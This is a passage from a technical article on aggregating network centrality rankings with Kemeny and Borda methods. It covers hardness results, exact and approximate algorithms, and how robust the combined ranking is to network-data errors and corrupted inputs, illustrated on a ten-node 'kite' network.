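Peters contributed mainly to the simplification. He also wrote the paper himself, because he finds current models very bad at explaining their thinking. He and several Claude models then formalized the argument in the proof checker Lean.

Madarasi had nearly finished an independent proof when Peters's paper appeared. His paper also shows that, with three rankings, it is hard even to check whether a given ordering is a Kemeny ranking, and hard to decide whether one node precedes another in every Kemeny ranking. The second result is inconvenient because an analyst would most like to report these necessary precedences.

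### How a ranking can solve a network problem

Both 2026 proofs start from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. On the kite, the best division puts 13 of the 18 links between the sides. One such division has Andre, Ed, Fernando, Garth and Ike on one side. Finding the best division is NP-hard in general. Peters translates the problem into three rankings as follows.

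Each node of the network becomes a gadget of six items, A to F, which the three rankings order like this:

- A, E, F, B, C, D
- B, D, F, A, C, E
- C, D, E, A, B, F

The rankings split two to one on every pair. The majorities follow the alphabet, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Exactly two of the 720 orderings override only three majorities. ABCDEF overrides those three exceptions, and DAEBFC overrides B over D, C over D and C over E. ABCDEF means the node is on the left side of the cut, and DAEBFC means it is on the right.

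Each link of the network adds two more items. Peters sets their majorities so that one item adds one unit less disagreement if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the other adds one unit less if at least one end is on the right. The ordering gets both reductions only if the link runs between the two sides. The ordering with the least disagreement therefore cuts as many links as possible, so a fast method for Kemeny rankings would also be a fast method for maximum cut.

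To keep the items for the links from disturbing the gadgets, Peters replaces each of a gadget's six items with a block of $M = 1000(n+1)^4$ copies, where $n$ is the number of nodes in the network. Overriding a majority between two blocks then adds $M^2$ disagreements, while a saving on a link avoids only $M$. He also adds isolated nodes between the original ones. The kite's ten nodes would become 60, and the three rankings would each have about 5 trillion items.

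### How much agreement makes the problem easy?

Those rankings are very different from centrality rankings, which agree on many pairs. If more than two thirds of the strict rankings agree on the order of each pair, the majorities form a complete order. That order is the only Kemeny ranking, and finding it takes on the order of $qN^2$ steps for $q$ rankings. Madarasi proves that if the requirement allows majorities of two thirds or less, the problem is NP-hard for every fixed $q \geq 3$.

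With six rankings, computing the Kemeny ranking is easy if, for each pair of nodes, at least five rankings agree on the order, but agreement among only four is not enough. With three rankings, the easy case requires all three to be identical, which leaves nothing to combine.

Some profiles below the threshold are hard, but others, including the kite's, are easy. NP-hardness describes how running time grows in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out solving a problem with several hundred nodes in a few seconds.

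### Exact solutions

The standard exact method is integer programming. For each pair of nodes, a variable $c_{ab}$ is 1 if the ordering puts $a$ above $b$ and 0 otherwise. A solver then minimizes

$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} \bigl(c_{ab}\,n_{ba} + c_{ba}\,n_{ab}\bigr)$$

subject to $c_{ab} + c_{ba} = 1$ for every pair and $c_{ab} + c_{bc} + c_{ca} \geq 1$ for every three nodes. The condition on three nodes prevents the ordering from going round in a circle.

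Going from 100 to 1,000 nodes raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500 and the number of conditions on triples from 323,400 to about 332 million. Phung and Hamel (2025) report in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* that a commercial solver on its own becomes slow and unpredictable from about 100 candidates.

Dividing the nodes into blocks first helps. If every node in one block beats every node in another by a majority, the winning block comes first in every Kemeny ranking. Otherwise some node from the losing block would be directly above one from the winning block, and swapping them would improve the ordering. The solver can then order each block separately. On the kite, the blocks are the six levels of the Kemeny ranking with ties, so each has at most two people.

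A single cycle can join many nodes into one large block, but majority rules can still settle individual pairs inside it. Suppose an ordering puts $b$ above $a$, with some other nodes between them, although a majority prefers $a$. We could move $b$ down to just below $a$, or move $a$ up to just above $b$. Either move gains the margin $m_{ab}$. Moving $b$ down loses $m_{bc}$ for each node $c$ in between, and moving $a$ up loses $m_{ca}$. Phung and Hamel prove that $a$ must be above $b$ in every Kemeny ranking if

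$$m_{ab} > \min_{0 \leq \alpha \leq 1} \sum_{c} \max\bigl(0,\; \alpha\, m_{bc} + (1-\alpha)\, m_{ca}\bigr),$$

where the sum covers every node $c$ that could still lie between them. Under this condition at least one of the two moves is an improvement.

Each time the test settles the order of a pair, fewer nodes could lie between other pairs, so repeating the test settles more pairs. On the kite, Jane loses to everyone, so the rule puts her last. Ike loses to everyone except Jane, so once she is placed, the rule puts him next to last.

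Phung and Hamel tested these techniques on a laptop, using PrefLib, a public library of real rankings. Of the more than 5,300 problems they report with at least 20 candidates, only four exceeded the solver's 300-second limit. The largest problems had between 321 and 1,080 candidates, but averaged 356. Even the noisiest of these took under four seconds on average.

The majority rules help much less when the rankings are noisy. In simulations with ten rankings of 500 candidates drawn from the Mallows model, the rules reduced the largest block from an average of 206 candidates to 30 when the noise parameter $\varphi$ was 0.85. When $\varphi$ was 0.95, the largest block still had about 496 candidates.

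The Kemeny ranking also seems harder to compute when there are few rankings to combine. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, simulated profiles of 50 candidates with $\varphi = 0.9$. The rules reduced the largest block from 41 candidates to 10 with 20 rankings, but only from 47 to 45 with five.

This calls for caution with centrality measures, since an analyst may have only three. The measures also disagree systematically, so success on PrefLib doesn't guarantee success on a network of the same size. It makes sense to compute the blocks and check their sizes. If the largest has a few dozen nodes, an exact solution is probably feasible.

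### What the approximation guarantees mean

An approximation with factor $c$ returns an ordering whose total Kendall distance to the inputs is at most $c$ times the minimum. The table assumes a fixed number of strict rankings.

| Method | Factor | Steps, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 5 | $N \log N$ |
| Copeland | 4 | $N^2$ |
| Footrule | 2 | $N^{2.5}$ |
| One input at random | 2, on average | $N$ |
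| KwikSort | 2, on average | $N \log N$, on average |

The footrule method is the earlier assignment method, which minimizes the total absolute difference in position. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that $d \leq F \leq 2d$, where $F$ is the total absolute difference between two rankings and $d$ is their Kendall distance. The footrule ordering has the smallest total $F$ across the input rankings, which is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's total $d$. Because $d \leq F$, the footrule ordering's total $d$ is also at most twice the Kemeny ranking's.

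The same inequality gives a short proof that Borda is a 5-approximation. Let $\pi^*$ be a Kemeny ranking, $K^*$ its average Kendall distance to the inputs and $\bar r(i)$ the average position of node $i$. Averaging over the inputs gives $\sum_i |\pi^*(i) - \bar r(i)| \leq 2K^*$. The Borda ordering $\beta$ sorts the nodes by $\bar r$, and no ranking has a smaller total absolute difference from these averages, so $\sum_i |\beta(i) - \bar r(i)| \leq 2K^*$ as well. The positions in $\beta$ and $\pi^*$ therefore differ by at most $4K^*$ in total, so the Kendall distance between the two rankings is also at most $4K^*$. By the triangle inequality, the average Kendall distance from $\beta$ to the inputs is at most $4K^* + K^* = 5K^*$.

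When there are few input rankings, picking one at random gives a better guarantee than the general factor of 2. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the distances from three input rankings to a Kemeny ranking, so the minimum total distance is $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$. The distance between inputs 1 and 2 is at most $d_1 + d_2$, and likewise for the other pairs. If we total each input's distances to the other two, the three totals add up to at most $4(d_1 + d_2 + d_3)$, so their average is at most 4/3 of the minimum. The best of the three inputs therefore has a total distance at most a third larger than the Kemeny ranking's.

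A method that throws away two of the three measures thus has a much better guarantee than Borda. This says more about the guarantees than about the methods. They cover the worst case, and much of the total distance is a fixed cost that no ordering can avoid. If every pair splits two to one, as in Peters's construction, even the worst possible ordering has at most twice the minimum total. On the kite, Borda's total was 14 against a minimum of 12, a factor of about 1.17. (A later section looks at the gap between Borda and Kemeny on real multilayer networks.)

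Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman introduced KwikSort, which adapts quicksort to rank aggregation. It picks a node at random, puts the nodes that beat it by a majority above it and the rest below, and repeats this within each part. If it puts $a$ above $b$ against the majority, then $a$ beats the chosen node, the chosen node beats $b$, and $b$ beats $a$, which is a cycle. KwikSort therefore never overrides a majority on a profile that has no cycles or tied pairs. Taking the better of KwikSort's ranking and a random input ranking lowers the expected approximation factor to 11/7.

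### Markov chains and local search

Dwork and colleagues also propose methods based on random walks, which have no guarantee. In their best-performing version, a walker at one node picks another at random and moves there if it is higher in a majority of the rankings. The nodes where the walker spends the most time come first. On the kite, the walker eventually reaches Fernando or Garth and never leaves, so one has to remove those two and start again to rank the rest.

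In tests on search results, the ranking from this walk disagreed with the input lists about half as much as Borda's ranking did. But each search engine supplied only its top 100 pages and the lists overlapped little, which is difficult for Borda. Centrality measures rank every node, so the walk's advantage may not carry over to centrality rankings.

Local search starts from any ordering and improves it. Dwork and colleagues' version adds the nodes one at a time from the top of the starting order and moves each new node up as long as a majority prefers it to the node directly above. When the procedure starts from the Borda ordering of the kite, Carol and Ed each move past Ike and stop, and these two swaps produce a Kemeny ranking. The procedure never makes an ordering worse, and it respects the division into blocks.

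Local search by adjacent swaps can get stuck when the majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier profile of four rankings xyz, two yzx and three zxy, the ordering zxy has a total distance of 12. Neither adjacent swap reduces this distance, but the Kemeny ranking xyz has a total of 10.

Phung and Hamel improve an ordering by cutting it into short segments and finding the optimal order within each one. They then shift the cuts by half a segment and solve again. For a fixed segment length, the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and different processors can handle different segments.

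A rougher method cuts oversized blocks into pieces and solves each piece exactly. In tests on simulated profiles of 50 candidates, with pieces of up to 16 candidates, one version found a Kemeny ranking in all 100 cases when each profile contained 20 rankings. With five rankings per profile, it found one in only 26 cases, although its total distance was still within 2 percent of the minimum on average.

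### A million nodes

A network of a million nodes has roughly 500 billion pairs, so storing their margins at one byte each takes 500 gigabytes, which fits on a large disk but not in an ordinary computer's memory. Computing the margins from three rankings takes only about 25 minutes at a billion comparisons a second. The integer program would be too large to solve, with more than $3 \times 10^{17}$ conditions on triples.

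Borda doesn't need the stored margins. Local search doesn't either, because a program can look up two nodes' positions in the three rankings whenever it has to compare them. Dwork and colleagues show that a method like merge sort needs about $N \log N$ comparisons to find an ordering that no swap of adjacent nodes can improve. For a million nodes, that is roughly 20 million comparisons, which take seconds. If every pair has a majority and the majorities form no cycles, the result is the Kemeny ranking.

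One can also check how good an ordering is without knowing the Kemeny ranking. For any ordering $\pi$, the distances from $\pi$ to $r_1$ and $r_2$ add up to at least $d(r_1, r_2)$. Adding the three such inequalities and dividing by two gives

$$K(\pi) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d(r_1,r_2) + d(r_1,r_3) + d(r_2,r_3)\bigr).$$

Computing the Kendall distance between two rankings takes only about $N \log N$ steps, so both an ordering's total distance and the lower bound are easy to calculate for a million nodes. If an ordering's total is 2 percent above the bound, it is at most 2 percent above the minimum. On the kite, counting half a point for each pair tied in only one ranking, the bound is (5.5 + 8.5 + 14)/2 = 14. The closeness ranking, which we already know is the best when ties are allowed, reaches this bound. When there are cycles, no strict ordering can reach the bound, so a gap doesn't prove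 that a better ordering exists.

An analyst who will act on only a hundred nodes can also take the top thousand under Borda and look for a Kemeny ranking of those. This can miss a node that Borda placed too low, and the thousand may come out in a different order than they would in a Kemeny ranking of the whole network. It still seems a better use of computing time than trying to order nodes ranked too low for the analyst to act on.

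### When a new ranking arrives

Sometimes the rankings arrive one by one, for example when an analyst recalculates a measure every day. The analyst can easily update a Borda ranking by keeping each node's total, adding the new points and sorting again. To replace an outdated ranking, the analyst first subtracts its points. The work for each update doesn't depend on how many rankings came before.

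Adding a new strict ranking changes the margin of every pair of nodes by one, so the old Kemeny ordering may no longer be optimal. It is still a good starting point for local search, because one ranking among many rarely reverses a large majority.

*Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (Alimi, Mehrabiun and Zarei, 2025) offers a compromise based on the footrule method. Its algorithm counts how often each node appears in the upper half of the rankings and places the nodes with the highest counts in the upper half of the combined ranking. It then divides each half in the same way until every node has its own position. An update takes on the order of $N \log N$ steps, however many rankings have already arrived. In the paper's tests, the results were close to the optimal footrule ordering.

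To add a guarantee, the algorithm also keeps one past ranking chosen at random. When the $m$-th ranking arrives, it replaces the kept one with probability $1/m$, so all rankings so far are equally likely to be the one kept. Returning the better of the two orderings gives an expected approximation factor of 2. But the counts take storage on the order of $N^2$, about a trillion entries for a million nodes, while Borda needs only a million totals.

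## How stable is the combined ranking when the network data are wrong?

Surveys miss friendships, and databases list interactions that don't exist. Such errors change the centrality values, which alters the input rankings and therefore the combined one. The measures are all computed from the same list of links, so one mistake usually affects several of them, and combining them may not average it out.

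### One missing link

Suppose a survey of the kite misses the link between Fernando and Heather. The table gives each person's values first with all the correct links and then without the missed one. Betweenness is the raw sum, before division by 36.

| Node | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando | 5 → 4 | 0.643 → 0.529 | 8.33 → 3.33 | 20 → 8 |
| Garth | 5 → 5 | 0.643 → 0.643 | 8.33 → 18.83 | 20 → 25 |
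| Diane | 6 → 6 | 0.600 → 0.600 | 3.67 → 6.17 | 14 → 19 |
| Heather | 3 → 2 | 0.600 → 0.500 | 14 → 14 | 10 → 1 |
| Andre | 4 → 4 | 0.529 → 0.450 | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0 → −3 |
| Beverly | 4 → 4 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.83 → 1.83 | 0 → 6 |
| Ike | 2 → 2 | 0.429 → 0.375 | 8 → 8 | −11 → −8 |
| Carol | 3 → 3 | 0.500 → 0.429 | 0 → 0 | −14 → −14 |
| Ed | 3 → 3 | 0.500 → 0.500 | 0 → 0 | −14 → −9 |
| Jane | 1 → 1 | 0.310 → 0.281 | 0 → 0 | −25 → −25 |

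Losing the link between Fernando and Heather lowers the degree of only those two people, but it lowers the closeness of six. Garth now has the only link between the cluster and the tail, so his betweenness more than doubles and passes Heather's. The Kendall distance between the rankings before and after the error is 3 for degree, 4 for betweenness and 6 for closeness, counting half a point for each pair that is tied in only one of the two rankings.

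Under Borda, Fernando drops from joint first to third, and Heather drops from fourth to fifth, behind Beverly. The Kemeny ranking becomes Garth, Diane, Fernando, Beverly, Heather, Andre, Ed, Carol, Ike, Jane. This is the only best ordering, whereas the correct data gave 16. The error removed the ties by breaking the kite's symmetry, so a unique Kemeny ranking does not show that the data are correct.

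### Which measures are most sensitive?

Segarra and Ribeiro (2014), in *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs*, study networks whose links have weights, such as travel times. They call a measure $C$ stable if, for every node $x$,

$$|C_G(x) - C_H(x)| \leq K_G\, d(G,H).$$

$G$ and $H$ are two versions of a network with the same links but different weights, and $d(G,H)$ is the sum of the absolute differences in weight. The constant $K_G$ may depend on $G$ but not on $H$.

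Degree, here the sum of a node's link weights, is stable with $K_G = 1$, because it can't change by more than the total change in the weights. For closeness, which Segarra and Ribeiro define as the sum of a node's distances, the constant is $N$, because the sum contains at most $N$ shortest paths and none of them changes in length by more than that total. For eigenvector centrality the constant is $4/(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two largest eigenvalues of the weight matrix, so the guarantee is weak when these are close.

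Betweenness has no such constant. In Segarra and Ribeiro's counterexample, two groups of three nodes have two equally short routes between them, one through $x$ and the other through $y$. Each route carries half the shortest paths, which gives $x$ a betweenness of 9 if we count every pair in both directions. If the links of $x$ become even slightly longer, all the shortest paths go through $y$, and the betweenness of $x$ falls to 0.

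Segarra and Ribeiro propose a stable alternative, which measures how much longer the paths between other nodes become when a node is removed. If another route is about as short as the one through the node, the node scores low, whichever route is slightly shorter. The measure works only on networks that stay connected after losing any one node, so it doesn't work on the kite, where Heather's value would be infinite.

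They also tested the measures on random networks, 100 of each size, by multiplying every weight by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01. In networks of 100 nodes, the largest change in any node's rank averaged 1.8 places for degree, 2.0 for eigenvector centrality, 2.6 for closeness, 5.9 for betweenness and 2.7 for the stable alternative to betweenness. The top five nodes kept their order in about 60 percent of networks for betweenness and in 75 to 95 percent for the other measures.

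The theorem covers the worst case, and the effects in real data can be smaller. In *Stability of network centrality measures*, Kardos, London and Vinkó (2020) tested it on changes that occur naturally, for example in a network of companies linked by how their share prices move together. For the stable measures, the values changed far less than the theoretical constants allow. They found betweenness still useful for understanding the networks, despite its instability.

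### When links are missing altogether

Segarra and Ribeiro's theorem assumes that the list of links is correct and only the weights are wrong. Shvydun (2025), in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, tested 16 measures on 113 real networks by adding and removing links. For each network and type of error, he made 1,000 altered copies, changing between 1 and 30 percent of the links, and compared the rankings before and after.

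Degree was the most stable measure when links were missing. Even with 30 percent of the links gone, its average Kendall correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.78, which would mean, if there were no ties, that about 89 percent of node pairs kept their order. Most measures in the betweenness family were the least stable. Shvydun's explanation is that removing a link often changes which paths are shortest but has less effect on their length, so closeness suffers less than betweenness.

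The betweenness family was also the least robust to added links, while the k-shell number and degree were the most robust. One statistic isn't enough to measure robustness. For example, after links were removed, the k-shell number's overall correlation remained high, but its set of top nodes changed a lot, probably because many nodes share the top level at first and removals shrink that group.

Most of these networks have fewer than 100 nodes, and 44 percent connect film characters who appear in the same scene. The film networks consist of overlapping cliques, so most characters have low betweenness and the few who bridge cliques have very high betweenness. Shvydun warns that the averages may not hold for large networks or other fields.

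Degree is robust partly because losing one link in an unweighted network lowers a node's degree by only 1, which can turn a lead into a tie but can't reverse it. Betweenness can change by much more, as Garth's did.

### Small gaps and secure ranks

A node's rank can be unstable even when its value is stable. If an error can change each value by up to $K_G\,d$, two nodes are certain to keep their order only when their values are more than $2K_G\,d$ apart. Large networks contain many pairs of nodes whose values are closer than that.

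Ghoshal and Barabási (2011), in *Ranking stability and super-stable nodes in complex networks*, studied the stability of PageRank rankings. They rewired networks at random while keeping each node's number of links, and called a rank stable if the gap to the next node was at least as large as the typical fluctuation. In four samples of the web, with roughly 280,000 to 880,000 pages each, only the top one to three pages had stable ranks. In two food webs, no node had a stable rank.

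The stability of the top ranks depends on how links are distributed. In some networks a few nodes have vastly more links than the rest, which separates the top nodes from one another. In others the top nodes have similar numbers of links, so a small disturbance can reorder them. Even in the first kind, the number of stable ranks grows very slowly with network size, and Ghoshal and Barabási expect fewer than ten in a network of ten million nodes.

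Borda and Kemeny ignore these gaps, so they can't tell a secure first place from a precarious one.

### How much can a combined ranking absorb?

Suppose the input rankings have no ties. An adjacent swap moves one node up a place and the other down a place. Each place is worth two Borda points, so the gap between the two nodes changes by 4, the most that one swap can change any gap. A node that leads another by $g$ points therefore stays ahead as long as there are fewer than $g/4$ swaps.

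We can strengthen this guarantee for large gaps. A swap changes the gap by 4 only if it exchanges the two nodes themselves, and every other swap changes it by at most 2. In each ranking, the lower node can overtake the higher one only once unless another swap undoes it. With $L$ input rankings, the higher node therefore also keeps its lead after any number of swaps below $g/2 - L$. For a gap of 100 points from three rankings, the guarantee rises from fewer than 25 swaps to fewer than 47.

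The experiments above report how many places nodes move, which is awkward to compare with a count of swaps. If no node moves more than $k$ places in one ranking, that ranking can change the gap between two nodes' Borda scores by at most $4k$ points. Using Segarra and Ribeiro's average movements for degree, closeness and betweenness, the total is $4 \times (1.8 + 2.6 + 5.9)$, or about 41 points. The Borda scores of 100 nodes in three rankings run from −297 to 297 at most, so evenly spaced neighbours would be 6 points apart, and nodes at least seven places apart would be fairly safe from this noise. In practice scores tend to bunch up, and where they do, nodes need to be more places apart to be equally safe.

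The Kemeny ranking depends only on the majority margins, so it can't change unless some margin does. Swapping two adjacent nodes in one input ranking changes only that pair's margin, by 2. A majority with margin $m$ therefore survives if there are fewer than $m/2$ swaps of that pair, but a single swap can reverse a two-to-one majority.

The same reasoning works for whole orderings. Swapping two adjacent nodes in one input ranking changes every candidate's total Kendall distance by exactly 1, up or down, so the difference between two candidates changes by at most 2. If the best ordering beats the next best by $\Delta$, it remains the best after fewer than $\Delta/2$ swaps. With three measures, $\Delta$ is often 1, so this guarantee doesn't cover even one swap.

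Kemeny does better than Borda if one measure is completely wrong and the others are right. On the kite, all three measures agree on 26 pairs, so however one ranking changes, the other two still form a majority on each of these pairs. Under Borda, reversing one strict ranking of ten nodes can change the gap between two of them by 36 points, which is more than the total gap between Fernando and Ike.

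### Why averaging helps less than expected

Sorting by Borda score is sorting by average position, so we can ask how much error remains in the average. Let $e_k$ be the error in a node's position in ranking $k$. Suppose each error has variance $v$, and any two have correlation $r$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} e_k\Bigr) = \frac{Lv + L(L-1)rv}{L^2} = v\Bigl(r + \frac{1-r}{L}\Bigr).$$

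If the errors are independent, $r$ is 0, and averaging five measures leaves a fifth of a single measure's error variance. With $r = 0.8$, it leaves 84 percent, so the typical error falls by only about 8 percent, about the same reduction as from averaging 1.2 independent measures. Adding more measures with this correlation can't bring the variance below 80 percent.

The formula also assumes that all the measures are equally noisy, which favours averaging. As a rough illustration, we can treat the shifts of 1.8, 2.6 and 5.9 places as the standard deviations of the errors in degree, closeness and betweenness. The average position then has an error of 2.2 places if the errors are independent, and 2.9 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Both are worse than degree alone, because betweenness gets a third of the weight and is more than three times as noisy as degree.

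Aggregation can also narrow the gaps between nodes' scores. Diane leads on degree and Heather on betweenness, and most of these leads cancel in the Borda scores. When the gaps are small, an error may reverse the order even after averaging has reduced it.

Degree may be very stable and still measure the wrong thing, so its stability is not enough reason to always use it. Stability is a reason to combine measures only if a test shows that the combined ranking is more stable.

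### Does the combined ranking move less than its inputs?

Very few studies seem to have directly tested how errors in the network data affect a combined ranking. Most robustness studies test only individual measures. The obvious experiment would be to alter many networks, recalculate and recombine the measures, and compare how far the combined ranking and each input ranking moved.

*Network-Guided Drug Repurposing for Hantaan Virus Infection in Endothelial Cells* goes further. It ranks proteins by the average of their degree, betweenness and closeness, after scaling each measure to run from 0 to 1. The researchers removed each of six biological samples in turn, rebuilt the network and ranked the proteins again. The new rankings always correlated above 0.93 with the reference ranking. When the researchers varied the rule for which genes to include, the correlation stayed above 0.88. These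 figures are reassuring, but they describe only the combined score, so degree alone might have been as stable. The study also averages values rather than ranks.

The kite is small enough for the direct comparison. Deleting the Heather–Ike or Ike–Jane link would disconnect the network and leave closeness undefined, so we delete each of the other 16 of its 18 links in turn and recalculate everything. The table gives the average Kendall distance from the original ranking, with half points for ties as before, and the average number of pairs whose strict order reverses. For Kemeny, a pair counts as reversed if every best ordering before the deletion ranks it one way and every best ordering afterwards ranks it the other way.

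| Ranking | Average distance | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2.75 | 0 |
| Closeness | 2.56 | 0.63 |
| Betweenness | 2.56 | 1.13 |
| Borda | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| Kemeny | – | 0.50 |

Overall, the Borda ranking changes more than any of its inputs. Compared with the average input, it changes more in 11 of the 16 cases, equally in three, and less only in the two where Fernando or Garth loses the link to Heather.

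Kemeny reverses fewer pairs than Borda, closeness or betweenness, but more than degree. This is partly because it orders fewer pairs to begin with, leaving Diane and Heather undecided. The example shows that combining rankings doesn't automatically make them more stable. But we can't infer from a ten-node network with this many ties what happens in a network of thousands, where scores vary more and a single link matters less.

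### When some input rankings are corrupted

In the cases so far, one error affects all the measures a little. Sometimes a few entire rankings are wrong, for example because some judges lie or some runs use a damaged file. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) measures how many wrong rankings it takes to change the combined ranking.

Let $p$ give the share of the inputs that each possible ranking makes up, and let $T(p)$ be the combined ranking. The breakdown function is

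$$\varepsilon^*(\delta) = \inf\Bigl\{\varepsilon > 0 : \sup_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\leq\varepsilon} d\bigl(T(p),T(q)\bigr) \geq \delta\Bigr\}.$$

$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ is the share of rankings someone must replace to turn $p$ into $q$, and $d$ is the share of pairs on which two combined rankings disagree. The function therefore gives the smallest share of input rankings an attacker needs to replace to change a share $\delta$ of the pairs in the result.

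In one example with four items, changing less than 5 percent of the distribution reverses more than half the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. If 52 of 100 rankings put $a$ above $b$, replacing three of those 52 with rankings that put $b$ above $a$ gives $b$ a majority of 51 to 49. When most pairs are this close, a few replacements can reverse most of the order.

The stability of the combined ranking depends much more on how closely the input rankings agree than on how many there are. If nearly all of them are identical, an attacker needs to replace a large share to change the result. If they are spread almost evenly over all possible orders, a tiny change to them can reverse the entire Kemeny ranking. Goibert and colleagues also consider a case where almost every ranking is one of two orders that differ only in a swap of two adjacent nodes. An attacker can very easily reverse that pair, but the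 rest of the order is secure.

They compare Kemeny with Borda and with the ranking that minimizes the total absolute difference in position. In the example, none of the three is the most robust at every $\delta$. They plot only lower bounds for Borda and the absolute-difference ranking, so the comparison is incomplete.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* compares Borda and Copeland in a simulation with 3,000 agents and seven items. Most agents start with a noisy copy of the true order, drawn from the Mallows model with $\varphi = 0.6$. The other 1 to 45 percent start with the exact reverse. Pairs of neighbouring agents then repeatedly average their information. The researchers ran 1,000 trials at each of 25 levels of contamination.

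Copeland started giving wrong orders at lower levels of contamination than Borda, but made smaller errors as the false information spread through the network. Both methods withstood far more contamination than the paper's worst-case theorem guarantees.

If one pools all the rankings at once, Copeland should start to misorder neighbouring items when more than 20 percent of the rankings are reversed. In the Mallows model, an honest ranking has two neighbouring items in the right order with probability $1/(1+\varphi)$, or 62.5 percent, so above that threshold fewer than half of all rankings get the pair right. The top and bottom items are in the right order in about 91 percent of honest rankings, so a majority of all rankings should still order them correctly until about 45 percent are reversed.

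These experiments apply better to a survey of hundreds of judges than to a handful of centrality measures, because with only three measures, corrupting a single ranking corrupts a third of the profile.

### Merging close nodes into ties

To make the combined ranking more stable, Goibert and colleagues tie nodes that the inputs barely separate. When the input rankings have no ties, Kemeny aggregation doesn't produce these ties even if they are allowed, so a separate step merges the nodes afterwards.

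The analyst sets a limit on how large a majority can be for two nodes to count as tied. Suppose the order is A, B, C, D, and B beats C in 52 percent of rankings, C beats D in 51 percent and B beats D in 70 percent. With a limit of 52 percent, the analyst can tie B with C or C with D, but not all three, because B's majority over D exceeds the limit.

The obvious procedure merges the closest levels first, here C and D. Goibert and colleagues prefer Downward Merge, which makes the most lopsided merger the limit allows, here B and C, and repeats this until no permitted merger remains. With different limits, Downward Merge can reach more of the reasonable groupings than the obvious procedure can.

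In tests with four items, merging made the result much harder to change when the inputs contained close pairs, and it barely increased the average distance to the inputs. It made no difference when the inputs were nearly unanimous or nearly uniform. How much information the ranking loses depends on the limit used for merging. At the extreme, all the nodes tie, so the ranking contains no information and nobody can corrupt it.

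On the kite, we can start from the Kemeny ranking with ties and merge levels whose members are never separated by more than a two-to-one vote. This leaves four levels:

- Fernando, Garth, Diane and Heather
- Andre and Beverly
- Carol, Ed and Ike
- Jane

The merged ranking orders 35 pairs instead of 41. Across the 16 deletions, the majorities reverse four times in total on these 35 pairs, compared with eight times on the original 41. This trade-off seems good for someone who wants a shortlist of four, but poor for someone who has to choose a single person.

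### A resampling test

The bounds above are usually too cautious to settle a practical case, so it is better to damage the network deliberately and see what happens. Ideally we would compare our ranking with the one from the true network. Since we don't have that network, we treat the observed one as if it were true, apply the kind of error we suspect and measure how far the ranking moves. *Influence of measurement errors on networks* finds that this approach gives a good estimate of a single measure's robustness in the vast majority of cases. The same idea works for a combined ranking:

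1. Decide which errors are plausible, such as 10 percent of links missing, and how they arise.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies of the network.
3. In each copy, calculate every measure and combine the rankings again. All the measures must use the same copy, or their errors will look independent when they aren't.
4. For each pair of nodes, record the share of copies in which each one ranks higher. For each node, record the range of its positions and how often it makes the shortlist.
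5. Do the same for each single measure, to see whether combining them helped.

Some copies of the network may be disconnected, and ordinary closeness is undefined on those. Harmonic centrality, one of the measures in Shvydun's study, avoids this problem by summing $1/d(i,j)$ over the other nodes, so an unreachable node contributes 0.

The choice of how to alter the network matters most. When the data come from a survey, dropping whole respondents is more realistic than altering each link independently, because someone who ignores the survey may lose many links at once. Independent changes are more convenient, and *Consistent Identification of Top-K Nodes in Noisy Networks* (2026) uses them to analyze when noisy data can still reveal the nodes with the highest degree. Non-random errors can also be less harmful than random ones. Martin (2020) found that measures were often more robust when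 the missing nodes tended to belong to the same community. He also found them more robust in networks where nodes have more links on average.

If the network is estimated from data, the analyst can resample those data. *A Network Approach to Studying the Associations Between Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Symptoms* repeatedly drops between 10 and 90 percent of the participants and recalculates each symptom's centrality. Its stability score is the largest share of participants that can be dropped while keeping, with 95 percent certainty, a correlation above 0.7 with the original values. The paper treats a score above 0.25 as moderate and one above 0.5 as strong. When links have confidence scores, as in protein databases, the analyst can instead vary the minimum score for including a link. *Measuring rank robustness in scored protein interaction networks* does this.

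The threshold for calling a node stable should not depend on the other nodes. *Assessing the impact of sampling bias on node centralities* removes 10 to 90 percent of the links in a yeast network and calls a node stable if the standard deviation of its rank is in the lowest quarter for that centrality measure, so about a quarter of the nodes will count as stable however noisy the data are. A fixed standard, such as keeping the same order in 90 percent of copies of the network, is more informative.

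The kite's 16 deletions are a small version of the test. The table shows what happened to the original order of four pairs under Borda.

| Original order | Borda lead | Kept | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heather above Andre | 10 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Fernando above Diane | 6 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Diane above Heather | 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Ike above Carol | 3 | 12 | 1 | 3 |

Ike's lead over Carol is half as large as Fernando's over Diane, but it holds slightly more often. The size of a Borda lead is only a rough guide to its stability, because one missing link can change several input rankings in the same direction.

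These shares depend on the errors we chose to simulate, so they aren't probabilities that the order is right. Deleting links doesn't account for friendships the survey never recorded. If the analyst suspects that many links are missing, some copies should also add links. Shvydun tried several ways to choose them, such as favouring nodes that already have many links or pairs with common neighbours. Links added completely at random changed the rankings most, so they are a cautious starting point when nobody knows which links are missing.

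## Does the combined ranking find influential nodes better?

A stable ranking can still put the wrong nodes first, so we also have to test it against outside evidence of influence.

### How to measure influence

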